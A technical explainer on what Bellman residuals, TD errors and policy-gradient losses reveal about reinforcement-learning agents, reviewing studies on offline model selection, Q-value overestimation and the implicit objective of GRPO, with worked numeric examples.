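$$\text{regret} \le \frac{C}{1-\gamma} \times \text{average residual over the sampled states},$$

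where $C$ is the largest ratio of how often the optimal policy visits a state to how often the algorithm samples it. The proof applies the performance-difference identity to the optimal policy's path. At each step there, the optimal action's advantage over the current policy is at most the residual.

This result is strong in theory because the coefficient involves only the optimal policy's visits and the discount factor enters as $1/(1-\gamma)$. For maximizing return, the only comparable bound that Geist and colleagues knew of has the same coefficient but a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. It also assumes that any mixture of two allowed policies is itself allowed, which was not generally true of the policies in their experiment. But the error terms in the two bounds measure different things, so comparing the bounds doesn't show which objective is better.

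The experiment used 100 randomly generated environments called Garnets. Each had 30 states and four actions, and every action led to one of two possible next states. Three states gave a random reward between 1 and 2, and the rest gave none. The discount factor was 0.99. The policy's action probabilities depended on eight random features of the state. Geist and colleagues computed all gradients exactly from the known environment and ran each method for 1,000 iterations, so neither sampling noise nor errors in a learned value function affected the results.

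When both methods weighted all states equally, policy search on return reduced regret more effectively than policy search on the residual. Reducing the residual also reduced regret, as the bound predicts. But in the runs that maximized return, regret could fall while the residual rose, and some policies with low regret had a high residual.

The residual can rise even as the return improves, as a variant of the two-state game shows. In this variant, B has a second action, *quit*, which gives no reward, and the agent goes from A 10% of the time and draws in B 60% of the time. B is then worth 6, going is worth 5.4, and A is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 5.4 = 5.04, so the residual in A is 5.4 − 5.04 = 0.36. If the agent learns to draw every time, going becomes worth 9 and A becomes worth 5.4. The return has improved, but the residual in A has risen to 3.6 because the agent now gives up more by stopping.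 The residual in B falls from 4 to zero, so whether the average rises depends on how the states are weighted. If three states like A led to B and all four counted equally, the average would rise from 1.27 to 2.70.

An algorithm that measures the residual only in A can also reduce it by making the agent worse. If the agent draws only five times in nine, going is worth exactly 5, the same as stopping. The residual in A is then zero, but the return has fallen from 5.04 to 5. The gradient that Geist and colleagues derived has two conflicting parts, one that raises the return from the sampled states and one that lowers the return from the states one greedy step later.

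Geist and colleagues then tested the effect of sampling. They measured regret from a single starting state and drew the training states from a mixture of that state and the states the optimal policy visits. By changing the proportions, they set $C$ to each whole number from 1 to 25. At $C = 25$, only 4% of the weight came from the optimal policy's distribution.

Policy search on return did equally well across the whole range of $C$, even though its bound contains $C$. Policy search on the residual matched it only at $C = 1$, which requires knowing which states the optimal policy visits. As $C$ increased, the regret of policy search on the residual rose steeply, then levelled off where the trained policy was no better than the initial one. Yet it reached a lower residual than policy search on return at every value of $C$.

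The researchers used a simple optimization method with a constant learning rate. To address the objection that a better optimizer would have helped, they plotted regret against the residual for every run. A better optimizer would move along these curves faster but would barely change the relationship between the two quantities. In the runs that maximized return, the quickest way to reduce regret often involved a large increase in the residual.

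Geist and colleagues concluded that the residual is generally a bad proxy for policy optimization. Their case is stronger because they tested the residual under ideal conditions, where noise and inaccurate values can't explain the failure. But the environments were small and random, and the residual of a policy's true values differs from the Bellman error of a learned $Q$, so the result doesn't show how DQN's loss would behave.

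### What minimizing the Bellman error can guarantee

Lee and Yang study the Bellman error of an estimate $Q$, and they note that this objective differs from the one Geist and colleagues tested. They minimize half the sum of the squared errors over all state-action pairs,

$$f = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s,a}\Big(Q(s,a) - \mathbb{E}\big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\big]\Big)^2.$$

For a fixed policy and linear features, this would be a bowl-shaped function. The maximum over actions makes it piecewise quadratic, with one piece for each greedy policy and kinks where the pieces meet. Such a function can have many poor local minima, but Lee and Yang proved that this one has none when every state-action pair has its own entry in a table. Its only stationary point, where descent could stop, is $Q^*$. A suitable form of gradient descent converges to it, though more slowly than repeatedly applying the Bellman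 equation.

When the estimates are linear in a set of features, repeated fitting may diverge, but gradient descent still approaches stationary points. There may be several of these, and Lee and Yang acknowledge that the policy at each one is hard to relate to the optimal policy. Their general guarantee is that the greedy policy's loss in action value is at most $\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{2f}$. This resembles Williams and Baird's bound, but $\sqrt{2f}$ is the square root of the sum of squared errors over every state-action pair. If a million pairs each have an error of 0.01, $\sqrt{2f}$ is 10, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ the bound is 1,980.

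They also show that the best linear estimate is close to $Q^*$ if the features can represent $Q^*$ closely. However, their bound allows the largest value error to be many times the distance between $Q^*$ and the closest linear estimate. For an environment the size of a Garnet, with 120 state-action pairs and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is about 2,180 times that distance.

A second version of the objective replaces the maximum with a smooth approximation, which removes the kinks. When the values are stored in a table, ordinary gradient descent then converges exponentially fast to the solution of the smoothed equation. With linear features, the gradient shrinks to zero. Lee and Yang give an example in which repeated fitting becomes unstable but this method finds a usable policy.

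These results concern optimization, specifically whether descent on the Bellman error leads to a useful solution. They don't address the coverage problem that Geist and colleagues found, because the sum includes every state-action pair and the formulas use the true transition probabilities. They also don't imply that the better of two unfinished agents has the lower Bellman error. In the original two-state game, $f$ is 18 for the pessimistic agent and 50 for the optimistic one, although only the pessimistic agent loses return.

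## Can TD error track progress or pick the best agent?

The guarantees for minimizing the Bellman error assume that an algorithm can compute it exactly. A real training run instead produces a curve of squared TD errors, averaged over the transitions the algorithm sampled. Engineers would like to use this curve to track an agent's progress and to choose among trained agents without running each one.

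### How the loss can rise while the agent improves

Suppose an agent must walk down a corridor 100 steps long to collect a reward of 1 at the far end. The discount factor is 0.99, and the network starts by predicting zero everywhere. Until the agent first reaches the end, every reward and every estimate is zero, so the TD loss is zero. The first successful episode contains one transition with an error of 1 and 99 with no error, so the loss, which is the average squared error, is 0.01. As the agent learns, its estimates grow toward their true values, which range from 0.37 at the entrance to 1 at the exit. If a typical TD error is then 0.15, the loss is 0.0225, more than twice the loss on the first successful episode, before the agent had learned anything about the route.

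The loss rose because the targets grew along with the estimates. Larger values have a similar effect in any task where returns grow. If TD errors stay at 5% of a typical value, the squared error is 0.25 when values are around 10 and 2,500 when they are around 1,000.

The loss can also fall while the agent gets worse. In the two-state game, an agent with perfect estimates goes to B and draws. Its squared TD error is 0 on the first move and 100 on the second, where the payout is random, so its loss is 50, the average of the two. A run of zero payouts might lower its estimate for B so far that it stops in A instead. Once the old transitions have left its replay buffer, its loss is 0, but its expected return has fallen from 9 to 5.

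New data can change the loss even if the network stays the same. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Deep Q-learning Algorithms*, call this change the loss shift. If $\mu_t$ is the distribution of the data in round $t$ of training, and $\epsilon_t$ is the Bellman error of the network at that point, the loss shift is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{t+1}}\left[\epsilon_t^2\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_t}\left[\epsilon_t^2\right].$$

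When the half-trained agent in the two-state game starts going to B, half of its transitions are draws with a squared Bellman error of 36, so its average squared error rises from 0 to 18 before any weight has changed.

Fu and colleagues tested whether such instability harms learning in eight small environments where they could compute the true values. Replay buffers greatly reduced the shift in the data, but the size of the shift barely correlated with return. Training that concentrated on high-error transitions shifted the data most and still performed well. Fast-moving targets were also harmless for large networks, and slowing them helped slightly only when the network's hidden layers had 4 or 16 units. These experiments covered every state and had no sampling noise, so they isolate the effect of a moving objective. They suggest that a jump in the loss does not by itself mean learning is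 going badly.

### What a TD curve measures in a deep network

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a community where a newcomer must work out a hidden rule, such as which door to leave by, from how others behave and what they get penalized for. The benchmark is mainly for language models, but for comparison the researchers trained a separate DQN on each of 50 rules, for a million steps each. They measured TD loss on fixed sets of transitions, so new data could not move the curves. The targets still changed, because each checkpoint computed them with its own target network.

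Li and colleagues warn that TD error, unlike a supervised validation loss, isn't measured against fixed labels, and that a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean better performance. They recommend reading the loss alongside the scale of the predicted values. They say a widening gap between training and validation loss deserves investigation but doesn't prove overfitting. To judge the quality of the policy, they rely on tests of its behaviour.

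Their return curves also had to be read against the reward scheme, which gave each agent +10 for reaching a goal, −0.1 per step, −5 for a collision and −20 for breaking the rule. During training the average return rose from large negative values to between −20 and −26. This rise didn't show that the agents had learned to reach goals, because an agent that spends all 200 steps of an episode without reaching a goal or incurring a penalty gets −20. In the final tests on the familiar layout, the agents completed only 11% to 16% of their goals and chose to wait on about 55% of steps. Agents trained without the penalties completed at least 98% of their goals there, but fewer than one in ten of their episodes was free of violations.

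"TD error" has had two meanings since Richard Sutton introduced the idea in 1988. One is the difference between a target and a prediction, which is what training software logs. The other is the change in the prediction after an update, divided by the learning rate. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors* (Rojas and Lee, 2026) calls these the explicit and implicit TD error and shows that they are guaranteed to be equal only when the values are stored in a table.

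The linear case shows why they differ. Take the TD error $\delta$ as target minus prediction. If the value estimate is $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of features, one update with learning rate $\alpha$ changes the weights by $\alpha\delta x$. The prediction then changes by $\alpha\delta\,(x \cdot x)$, so

$$\text{implicit TD error} = \delta\,\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

With features (1, 2), an explicit error of 1 produces an implicit error of 5. Updating on a batch adds another difference, because each transition's update also changes the predictions for the others. Deep networks have no simple formula for the difference, so Rojas and Lee measured it in a pendulum task and the Atari game Breakout. It was larger for more complex networks and shrank as learning converged. A logged TD error is therefore a poor measure of how much the network's predictions are changing, especially early in training.

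The difference between explicit and implicit TD error affects algorithms that reuse the error, such as those that use it to update a running estimate of the average reward. In Breakout, updating with the explicit error could make this estimate diverge, while the implicit error made it more stable and gave higher scores early in training. These results don't show that either error tracks return.

A single averaged error also hides where the errors occur. In *A Loss Landscape Visualization Framework for Interpreting Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and Gill (2026) study an actor-critic controller for spacecraft and argue that neither the reward nor the TD error shows exactly why training fails. Among other remedies, they plot TD error against the spacecraft's state to identify the situations that produce the largest errors.

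### When predicted values soar and scores fall

Some engineers also plot the average predicted value, which should rise as an agent improves. In Q-learning it can rise without any improvement, because the target uses the highest of several noisy estimates. Suppose two actions are each worth 10, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The higher estimate is 11 three quarters of the time and 9 otherwise, so it averages 10.5. The target is therefore too high by 0.5 on average, even though neither estimate is biased.

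The bias accumulates because each inflated estimate becomes part of the target for the state before it. If the same bias of 0.5 enters at every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimates settle $0.5 \times 0.99/0.01 = 49.5$ above the true values. They then agree with their targets on average, so the average TD error is zero and doesn't reveal the bias.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed this overestimation in Atari games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates grew so large that they were plotted on a logarithmic scale, and the agent's scores dropped when the overestimation began. The paper's fix, Double DQN, uses the current network to choose the best next action but takes that action's value from the frozen copy. If the two networks' errors were independent, the average in the example would be 10 instead of 10.5. In the experiments,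 Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the returns its final policies earned, and training was more stable.

The errors of Double DQN's two networks are not independent, since one network is an older copy of the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) reports that this is why Double DQN still overestimates values. The paper's method trains two value functions and uses each to evaluate the other's choices. It reduced overestimation more than Double DQN did and beat it in 47 of 57 Atari games. An engineer can check any run for overestimation by comparing the value predicted at the start of an episode with the discounted return the agent then collects.

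### Choosing an agent from a log

That check requires running the agent, which isn't always possible. A hospital can't try a hundred treatment policies on patients to find the best one. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm trains only on logged data. Engineers typically train many candidates with different hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate and network size), then have to choose one using the log alone. The TD error on the log is an obvious criterion because it takes little compute and requires no further interaction with the environment.

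Researchers often judge a criterion by its rank correlation with return. This is 1 if the criterion puts the candidates in order of increasing return, −1 if it puts them in the reverse order, and near 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Irpan, Rao and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification*, measured it on tasks where every attempt ends in success or failure. They compared the TD error with their own criterion, SoftOPC:

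| Task | TD error | SoftOPC |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one successful path in a binary tree | −0.15 | 0.51 |
| Pong, first point only | −0.18 | 0.75 |
| Simulated robot grasping, training objects | −0.37 | 0.76 |
| Simulated robot grasping, new objects | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| Real robot grasping | 0.48 | 0.94 |

TD error was somewhat informative about return in simulated grasping, where the researchers evaluated hundreds of checkpoints. But the relationship had the opposite sign on the real robot, so an engineer who followed the pattern from simulation would have tended to pick the worse models. The real-robot result rests on only 15 models, whose success rates ranged from 17% to 91%. A linear fit to TD error explained at most 17% of the variation in return on any task.

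Irpan and colleagues also explain why even a perfect measurement might fail. The greedy policy depends only on the order of the values. Doubling all the optimal values in the two-state game gives 10 for *stop*, 18 for *go* and 20 for *draw*. The agent still chooses *go*, but its estimates for *stop* and *draw* now have Bellman errors of 5 and 10.

SoftOPC instead compares values with one another, by taking the average estimated value of the actions in successful attempts and subtracting the average over all attempts. It doesn't treat every action in a failed attempt as bad, because a failed attempt may contain many good ones. It applies only to tasks with a single success-or-failure reward, and multiplying every value by 10 also multiplies the score by 10. Simulation results for such criteria may not carry over to the real world. Another score, based on the estimated advantages of logged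 actions, had correlations of about 0.8 in simulated grasping but only 0.50 on the real robot.

Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020) ran a larger comparison in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, with 256 policies per task. The tasks ranged from simple control problems to a humanoid with 56 degrees of freedom and camera input. The researchers report that TD error ranked policies quite poorly overall. However, they averaged signed errors, so overestimates and underestimates could cancel. The result is therefore weaker evidence against the squared error that algorithms minimize.

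The paper's most reliable criterion was the value of the starting states, re-estimated for each policy with FQE. Its rank correlation with return was above 0.9 on most tasks for two algorithms that keep the policy close to the logged behaviour. The correlation was much lower on the humanoid tasks for D4PG, which lets the policy favour any action with a high estimated value. The values D4PG learned during training made it look like the best algorithm on some humanoid tasks when it was the worst. FQE reduced this overestimation but did not remove it.

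In *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a study aimed at healthcare, Tang and Wiens (2021) report that their experiments agree with the two earlier studies. They attribute the loss's poor rankings to overestimated values.

One drawback of FQE is that someone must choose its network, learning rate and other settings. Lee, Tucker and colleagues observe in *Oracle Inequalities for Model Selection in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) that using such an evaluator without further care only shifts the selection problem to the evaluator. In *Hyperparameter Selection Methods for Fitted Q-Evaluation with Error Guarantee* (2022), Miyaguchi developed four methods for choosing FQE's settings.

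Lee and colleagues take a different approach to the narrower problem of choosing among families of functions, each of which contains the one before. Their algorithm, ModBE, trains with a small family, then tests whether a larger family fits the same regression targets significantly better. If so, it discards the smaller family. Because both families are fitted to the same targets, random noise doesn't bias the comparison. With good coverage, ModBE's regret shrinks at the same rate as if the smallest Bellman-complete family had been known in advance. The method can't compare arbitrary finished agents.

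### Estimating the true Bellman error

Zitovsky, de Marchi and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection*, argue that researchers abandoned the Bellman error too soon. They give three reasons why it may have performed badly in earlier studies: the researchers estimated it inaccurately, the data explored too little, or every candidate's error was too high. Their algorithm, Supervised Bellman Validation (SBV), addresses the inaccuracy. It works as follows:

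1. Put 80% of the logged episodes in a training set and the rest in a validation set.
2. Train the candidates $Q_1, \dots, Q_M$ on the training set.
3. For each candidate, compute the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_m(s',a')$ for every training transition. Fit a separate regression model, the Bellman network, to predict this target from $s$ and $a$.
4. On the validation set, average the squared difference between $Q_m(s,a)$ and the Bellman network's prediction.
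5. Choose the candidate with the smallest average.

Regression with squared error learns the average target for each state and action, which is what the definition of the Bellman error uses. In the earlier coin-flip game, the raw squared TD error favoured a wrong set of values. With an accurate Bellman network, SBV gives the correct values an error of 0. The wrong values have squared errors of 0 on the flip and 25 on the payout, which average 12.5, so SBV ranks the two sets correctly.

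The Bellman network has settings too, but an engineer can tune them like those of any supervised model. Each candidate's targets are fixed before the regression starts, so the regression error on the validation set is a fair guide to which settings work best. FQE has no such guide for choosing its settings. In one of the researchers' datasets, the three policies FQE ranked highest scored 0.239 with one choice of settings and 0.878 with another, on a scale from 0 to 1.

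Zitovsky and colleagues first studied a toy environment with four states and 30 candidate value functions, including the optimal one. They called a candidate's Bellman error high if it exceeded the error of predicting zero everywhere. Among the high-error candidates, the one with the lowest error had a return of 0.185, while the highest return was 0.953. Ranking these candidates by error was useless because errors that large are compatible with almost any return. Once the set included candidates with low errors, the top-ranked ones all had returns close to the optimum, because a low Bellman error limits how bad a policy can be.

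They then varied how random the environment was. Selection by raw TD error got rapidly worse as the noise increased, while SBV stayed stable. In two larger simulations, raw TD error worked well for balancing a bicycle, which involved little noise, but poorly for a noisy mobile-health problem with only 30 short episodes per dataset. SBV worked well in both.

The hardest test used four Atari games, each with three datasets of 12.5 million transitions. The candidates were shallow and deep DQN networks saved at 50 points during training, except in Pong, which had only shallow ones. The table shows the average return of the five candidates that each method ranked highest, scaled so that 0% is the average for the five worst candidates and 100% is the average for the five best.

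| Method | Pong | Breakout | Asterix | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBV | 95% | 81% | 69% | 65% |
| Raw TD error on held-out data | 87% | 64% | 60% | 47% |
| Importance sampling | 66% | 37% | 43% | 24% |
| FQE (one dataset per game) | 98% | 41% | 53% | 34% |

(Importance sampling reweights logged episodes by how likely the candidate would have been to take the same actions.) SBV did best in three games and came close in Pong. The raw TD error, despite its poor reputation, also beat FQE in the same three games. FQE scored low there because it ranked shallow networks above deep ones, although the deep networks produced the best agents. FQE was better at deciding when to stop training a single network.

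SBV was accurate on Atari, though it needed almost a week per dataset on six A100 GPUs, compared with under ten minutes for the smaller problems. But when the researchers offered it only shallow networks on Atari, all of which had large Bellman errors, it picked candidates much worse than the best available. SBV can't yet tune actor-critic or policy-gradient methods, and it suits tasks with a limited set of actions better than continuous control.

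The regression error was also useful for designing networks. On one Seaquest dataset, the researchers tried four network designs, both as Bellman networks and as DQN's own network. Ranking the designs by regression error, lowest first, gave the same order as ranking them by the DQN agent's return, highest first. The worst design had an error of 0.097 and a return of 7,169, while the best had an error of 0.065 and a return of 22,573.

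### Held-out TD error during training

A held-out set can also help while an agent is still collecting data. Too many gradient updates per step of experience make an agent perform worse, even though more updates should let it learn more from the same data. In 2019, Fu and colleagues found that too many updates caused overfitting in their small environments. They got a modest improvement by stopping each round at the network with the lowest exact Bellman error or the highest true return, but in practice an agent doesn't have the information either rule needs.

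Li, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting*, looked for the cause in simulated robot tasks, using an actor-critic algorithm called soft actor-critic. They concentrated on fish-swim, the task where extra updates did most harm, and tested one explanation after another:

- Poor exploration might have been to blame, so they trained on data that a successful agent had already collected, revealed in its original order. Extra updates still hurt.
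- The changing mix of data might have been the problem, so they shuffled the recording first. Extra updates still hurt.
- The critic might have overvalued unfamiliar actions. The gap between its values for the policy's actions and for the logged ones tracked failure in some tasks, but not in fish-swim.

The TD error on held-out transitions was a better indicator. The researchers compared it with other measures by training agents with 1, 3, 9 and 20 updates per step and using each measure to choose among the four. The table gives the chosen agent's average rank by actual return, where 1 is best and a random choice would average 2.5.

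| Measure | Fish-swim | Seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TD error on training data | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Overvaluation of unfamiliar actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |
| Bias of the value estimates | 2.22 | 1.70 |
| TD error on held-out data | 1.36 | 1.61 |

Held-out error was far better than training error in fish-swim, where training error was hardly better than chance. Across seven tasks, held-out error's advantage was only about 0.1 of a rank, with a standard error of about 0.05 on each figure. Li and colleagues call high held-out TD error the main culprit, but the table supports that claim more strongly for fish-swim than for the seven tasks as a whole. They also allow that the apparent overfitting may occur alongside other causes or result from them.

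Several established remedies, including weight decay, dropout and periodically resetting the network, also lowered the held-out TD error, but none was best on every task. The researchers therefore built AVTD, which trains several agents on a shared replay buffer, each with a different remedy, and lets the agent with the lowest held-out TD error choose the actions. They report that AVTD often matched or beat the best single remedy. AVTD doesn't need a separate trial of each agent, which matters when experience is hard to collect.

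Network size and batch size also affect the gap between training and held-out error. In *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) trained networks with layers 256 to 4,096 units wide on batches of 4 to 4,096 transitions. Larger batches generally lowered the training TD error at every width, but in narrow networks they eventually raised the held-out error, an effect the researchers call TD-overfitting. Wide networks could use much larger batches before this happened.

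The wider networks had lower errors on both sets, so this differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a large model memorizes its training set. The researchers' explanation is that a narrow network must use the same features for many different states, so fitting the targets for some transitions disturbs its values for other states. The next targets are then computed from those values. A large batch makes each update more precise, so the network fits its poor targets more closely.

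To test this, they trained a second, passive critic to fit the main network's targets without influencing them. When the main network was narrow, the passive critic's held-out error was high, and widening the passive critic helped only a little. When the main network was 2,048 units wide, even passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units could fit its targets well. The quality of the targets therefore mattered more than the capacity of the network learning them. An engineer who compares two runs by training TD error may therefore be favouring the one with the larger batch.

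### When a lower error picks the better agent

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of candidates. A quarter of Paine and colleagues' candidates were trained by behaviour cloning, which copies the logged actions and doesn't use its critic, so the critic's TD error can't influence the policy. In Zitovsky and colleagues' Atari test, every policy was greedy with respect to the value function being evaluated, so a more accurate function could directly improve the policy's choices.

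The Atari candidates also came from variants of one algorithm, as did the agents that Li and colleagues compared. Fujimoto and colleagues had found that Bellman error tracks value error well among estimates from a single algorithm on the right data, but can mislead badly when the estimates come from different algorithms. Using one algorithm isn't sufficient, though, because Irpan and colleagues' grasping models in simulation all came from one algorithm and their TD errors were only moderately informative.

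Data coverage helps explain the successes. The Atari logs cover a DQN agent's whole training, from random play to competence, and AVTD's held-out transitions come from the buffer its own agents are filling. Holding out part of a narrow log protects against overfitting the recorded transitions, but the held-out part has the same gaps as the rest.

Whether the raw TD error is good enough depends on how noisy the environment is. In a nearly deterministic simulator, it takes little compute and is close to the squared Bellman error. If rewards or transitions are random, an engineer needs something like SBV's regression and enough compute to run it.

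Zitovsky and colleagues' threshold offers a rough check on whether any candidate is good enough to make the ranking informative. Predicting zero everywhere has a mean squared Bellman error equal to the average squared expected reward, which SBV's regression step can estimate from the log. If no candidate has a lower error than the zero prediction, their order means little. But a candidate that fails the check may still be a good agent. In the corridor, the zero prediction has an error of 0.01 on a log of successful walks, while the agent that had learned the route had a loss of 0.0225.

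## What do the policy loss and the value loss tell you in policy-gradient training?

Engineers design the policy loss in PPO or GRPO so that its gradient points toward higher return. Unlike TD error, the loss doesn't measure error, and its value can be the same for a model that fails every task and one that solves them all. PPO also trains a critic, whose value loss does measure prediction error, but a critic can be very inaccurate and still improve training a great deal.

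### How the policy loss gets its gradient

The goal is to raise the expected return

$$J(\theta) = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\tau$ for a possible episode and $R(\tau)$ for its return. Changing the weights changes how probable each episode is, but not what it pays. Since $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_\tau \pi_\theta(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau) = \mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(\tau)\right].$$

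The policy gradient is an average over episodes, so the agent can estimate it by acting. The log-probability of an episode is the sum of the log-probabilities of the agent's actions, plus terms for the environment's chance events. Those terms don't depend on the policy's weights and drop out of the gradient, so the agent doesn't need a model of its environment.

Two changes make the estimate less noisy without changing its average. An action can't affect earlier rewards, so the algorithm counts only later ones. It also subtracts a baseline $b(s)$, a number that depends on the state but not on the action. The baseline has no effect on average because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

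$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,b(s)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = 0.$$

With the state's value as the baseline, what remains is the advantage. Software differentiates the policy loss

$$L(\theta) = -\,\text{average of } \hat A\,\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

while holding the recorded actions and advantages constant. At the weights that generated the data, the gradient of $L$ is an estimate of $-\nabla J$, up to a constant factor. Any other function with the same gradient at that point would produce the same update, so the value of $L$ is arbitrary.

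In the two-state game, for example, if the agent goes from A with probability $p$, its expected return is $5 + 4p$. With exact advantages, the average loss over its decisions in A is $-4p(1-p)\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$.

| Probability of going | Expected return | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 5.40 | 0.79 |
| 0.50 | 7.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 8.60 | −0.79 |
| 0.99 | 8.96 | −0.18 |
| 1.00 | 9.00 | 0 |

The agent improves with each row, but the loss falls and then rises. The loss is zero both when the agent chooses by coin flip and when it chooses perfectly.

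### What a falling policy loss can mean

Reducing the loss on a fixed batch can also make the agent worse. Suppose the coin-flipping agent plays two episodes. It stops in one and earns 5, and it goes in the other and gets 0 from the draw. State A is worth 7 to this agent, so the advantages are −2 for stopping and −7 for going, and the loss is $3.5\ln p + \ln(1-p)$. Gradient descent on this batch makes going ever less likely, and the loss falls with no lower limit. By the time $p$ reaches 0.01, the loss has fallen from −3.1 to −16.1 and the expected return from 7 to 5.04.

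OpenAI's tutorial warns that after the first gradient step on a batch, the loss has no connection to performance, and that driving it toward minus infinity will usually ruin the policy. Researchers sometimes call this overfitting to the batch, but the tutorial cautions that the term doesn't refer to generalization error here. It says the loss function "means nothing" and advises engineers to watch the average return instead. The documentation of Stable-Baselines3, a library of reinforcement-learning algorithms, notes that the value of the policy-gradient loss "does not have much meaning".

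That verdict is right about the logged curve but too strong for a single small update. Because the gradients of the loss and the return are opposite, a small fall in the loss on an accurate batch corresponds to an equal gain in return. With exact advantages, the coin-flipping agent's loss on the data it collected at $p = 0.50$ is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$. Raising $p$ to 0.51 lowers this loss by 0.04 and raises the return by 0.04. Raising $p$ to 0.99 lowers the loss by 4.6 but raises the return by only 1.96, because the policy has moved far from the one that produced the data.

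An improvement in the policy may not show up in the return. A robot that gets a reward only for placing a part within 1 mm of its target gets no reward for reducing its typical error from 10 mm to 5 mm. Although a moderate change in the policy loss means little, a sudden, very large increase in its magnitude is usually a sign of trouble.

PPO's clipped loss remains useful for slightly longer, which allows several steps per batch. It replaces $\log\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ with the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one, and clips that ratio. Before the first step every ratio is 1, so the loss is minus the average advantage. Implementations commonly normalize the advantages in each batch to have a mean of zero, so the loss starts at zero on every batch, however good or bad the policy is.

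### Why GRPO's loss is zero

GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group by construction. In the earlier example, four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 had advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. If the answers are equally long, the loss before the first step is

$$-\tfrac14(1 + 1 - 1 - 1) = 0.$$

The gradient is nonzero, so the update raises the probability of the two right answers and lowers that of the two wrong ones. In the simplest case, the model picks between one right and one wrong answer with equal probability. The slope of the loss with respect to the log-odds of the right answer is then −0.5, so a gradient-descent step makes the right answer more likely.

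If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the loss is again zero, but this time the gradient is zero too. A loss of zero can therefore mean that the model is learning, that it has nothing left to learn from the prompt, or that it can't solve the prompt at all. You can tell these cases apart by the average training reward.

(The advantages are exactly ±1 only if the software divides by the population standard deviation. *SPPO* (2026) describes GRPO with the sample standard deviation, which would make them ±0.87 here. The loss is still zero.)

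Groups without a gradient become common as a model masters its prompts. With eight answers per group, a model that is right 90% of the time gets all eight right in 43% of groups, and one that is right 99% of the time does so in 92%. *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recovers some signal from such groups by giving correct answers a bonus if they differ from earlier ones. When every answer in a group is wrong, the method starts new attempts from a promising partial answer. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 47.1% with GRPO to 52.0% with *ExTra*. The method adds the bonus after normalization, so a group of correct answers can now have a negative loss that reflects how varied the answers are.

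Answer length can also move the loss. The original GRPO formula averages over the tokens in each answer and then over answers, so lengths cancel. Hugging Face's manual explains the drawback, which is that this formula penalizes long wrong answers too little. Each token in a 300-token answer gets a third of the weight of a token in a 100-token answer. One alternative averages over all the tokens in the group. If the two right answers have 100 tokens each and the two wrong ones have 300, the loss becomes

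$$-\frac{200 \times 1 - 600 \times 1}{800} = 0.5.$$

If the wrong answers later shrink to 100 tokens, the loss falls to zero even if the model is no more accurate. If they become shorter than the right answers, the loss turns negative. A third formula divides by a constant instead, such as the maximum answer length, to remove a remaining length bias from the gradient, but its loss still depends on the difference in length between right and wrong answers.

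A KL penalty has a similar effect. It adds $\beta$ times the model's estimated divergence from its reference version to the loss. If the advantages cancel, only this term is left. With $\beta = 0.04$, the loss then rises from 0 to 0.02 as the divergence grows from 0 to 0.5. Someone who saw only that curve might think training was failing, but a model has to move away from its starting point to learn anything.

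### What GRPO maximizes

The printed loss says nothing about progress, but the GRPO update does climb a definite objective. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, worked it out for rewards of 0 and 1. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers a given prompt correctly. In a very large group, the mean reward is $p$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average gradient, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales it, so the expected update is

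$$\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla\left(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\right).$$

GRPO therefore maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over prompts, not the average of $p$. This function rises from 0 to $\pi$ as $p$ goes from 0 to 1 and is steepest at the two ends. Raising a prompt's success rate from 0% to 10%, or from 90% to 100%, adds 0.64 to that prompt's term, while raising it from 45% to 55% adds only 0.20.

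Other algorithms have different implicit objectives. Plain policy-gradient training maximizes the average success rate. Sampling answers and training only on the correct ones comes close to maximizing the average of $\log p$, which gives far more weight to hard prompts than to easy ones.

An update can improve one of these objectives and worsen another when the model can't improve on every prompt at once. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on one prompt from 50% to 45% and raises it on another from 1% to 5%. The average success rate falls from 25.5% to 25%. The arcsine objective loses 0.10 on the first prompt and gains 0.25 on the second, so it rises overall.

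If the model is flexible enough to solve every prompt, all the objectives have the same maximum. Davis and Recht compare choosing among them to choosing between hinge and logistic loss in classification, and see no reason to prefer any transformation over the plain success rate. They also note that none of these methods can make progress if the model never produces a correct answer.

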